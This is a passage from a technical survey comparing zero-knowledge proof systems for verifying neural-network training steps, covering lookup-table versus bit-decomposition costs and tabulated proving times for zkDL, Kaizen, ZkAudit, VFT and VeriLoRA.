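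The proof system, halo2, arranges the computation in a grid whose number of rows must be a power of two. The lookup table has to fit into these rows, so doubling the table can double the grid. If one backward pass leaves rows unused, the prover can pack several passes into the same grid. Proof size and verification time hardly changed with precision. An image proof stayed at about 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to verify.

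With bit decomposition, the work grows linearly with the number of bits of precision. zkDL writes each product as 48 bits at a scale factor of S = 2¹⁶. One more fractional bit adds two bits to the product, or about 4%, and eight more would raise the total from 48 to 64 bits, an increase of one third. If ZkAudit's proving time kept doubling with each added bit, eight more bits would raise it from 328 seconds to about 23 hours per image.

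At low precision, bit decomposition requires the prover to commit to more values than a lookup does. In VeriLoRA's lookup protocol, the prover commits to two field elements per value and two per table row. The comparison below covers range checks on one million values.

| Method | 16-bit values | 24-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| Bit decomposition | 16 million bits | 24 million bits |
| One table of all values | 2.1 million elements | 35.6 million elements |
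| Lookups of 8-bit digits | 4 million elements | 6 million elements |

A committed bit takes less work than a full field element, so the rows don't translate directly into time. But they show that splitting numbers into digits avoids the exponential growth. Splitting works for range checks and, as VeriLoRA's softmax shows, for exponentials. Functions such as GELU and the inverse square root don't split this way, so they need interpolation or a separate arithmetic check to avoid very large tables.

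### Reported times for a training step

The table lists the main published figures. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mostly of historical interest because they cover small networks or single images.

| System and year | What one step covers | Hardware and proof system | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, 2023 | Fully connected network, 10.5 million weights, batch of 64 | One A100; sumcheck | 49 s sequentially, 0.86 s combined | 46 s sequentially, 0.19 s combined |
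| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights, batch of 16 | Sumcheck with recursion | 22 min | 0.1 s for the whole run |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, one image | AWS g4dn.8xlarge; halo2 | 47.5 to 328.3 s | 0.01 s |
| VFT, 2025 | Adapters of rank 8 or 16 with AdamW, 2,048 tokens | Two to four 80 GB GPUs; recursive proofs | 16.8 to 31.2 s | Under 0.2 s for the final proof |
| VeriLoRA, rerun in 2026 | Adapters on a 7B or 13B model, 2,048 tokens | One 80 GB A100; sumcheck and lookups | 253 s (7B), 327 s (13B) | 40 s (7B), 47 s (13B) |

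These times don't form a ranking because the systems use different models, batch sizes, fields, scale factors and hardware, and they don't prove the same operations. Some timings also leave out work. For example, VeriLoRA's time per step excludes commitments, which the paper reports separately as 156 to 554 seconds.

Sun and colleagues report that, in zkDL, combining proofs within one training step reduces proving time from 49 to 6.2 seconds. Combining them across 16 steps reduces it to 0.84 seconds per step, after which GPU memory prevents further speedup. Proofs still shrink as more steps are combined. With 1,024 steps, the proof takes 33 bytes per step, excluding commitments, compared with 85 kilobytes for a sequential proof.

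Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 quadruples the number of ReLU bits but adds less than 10% to zkDL's sequential proving time. Fixed overheads and work on the weights therefore probably take up most of the proving time, even without the range checks for the update. With those checks included, a complete step could take considerably longer than 0.86 seconds.

The preprint of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports the 22 minutes for Kaizen. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for the same network, possibly from a later version. Kaizen's network has about as many weights as zkDL's but requires more computation per image. If its inputs are 32 × 32 pixels, a standard VGG-11 has about 150,000 activations per image, compared with 8,192 in zkDL's network. Kaizen's recursive proofs add more computation.

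*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (VFT) reports the shortest proving times among the language-model systems, but they are hard to reconcile with the counts above. Doubling the adapter rank nearly doubles the proving time, from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. If the time grows linearly with rank, only 2.4 seconds go to work that doesn't depend on rank, including softmax and the products with frozen weights. That work should take most of the time at 2,048 tokens. If the timings also use the paper's default batch of 64 sequences, VFT is nearly a thousand times faster per token than VeriLoRA. The base model may be very small, or the proof may omit much of the forward and backward pass. The final proof for a run is about 4 to 6 megabytes.

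The VeriLoRA measurements are therefore the best recent figures for a step on a large language model, given the doubts about its printed gradient formulas. Memory is also a constraint, since the 13-billion-parameter step at 2,048 tokens used 56 gigabytes, more than a 40-gigabyte GPU can hold.

Xia and colleagues say the 7-billion-parameter proof takes 11,100 times as long as an ordinary training step, which implies that the ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds. An A100 at peak speed would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, so their baseline probably covers only part of the model. The developers' own estimate of about 1,000 times is more plausible.

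None of these measurements covers Adam on all the weights of a large model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the count above gives 91 billion range checks per step for the optimizer alone.

Tan and colleagues note that the work of proving a whole training run is proportional to the number of iterations. VeriLoRA takes 253 seconds to prove one example of 2,048 tokens, so proving one pass over 200,000 such examples would take about 1.6 years on one GPU. A trainer who stored the state at each step could spread the proofs over 100 GPUs and finish in about six days.
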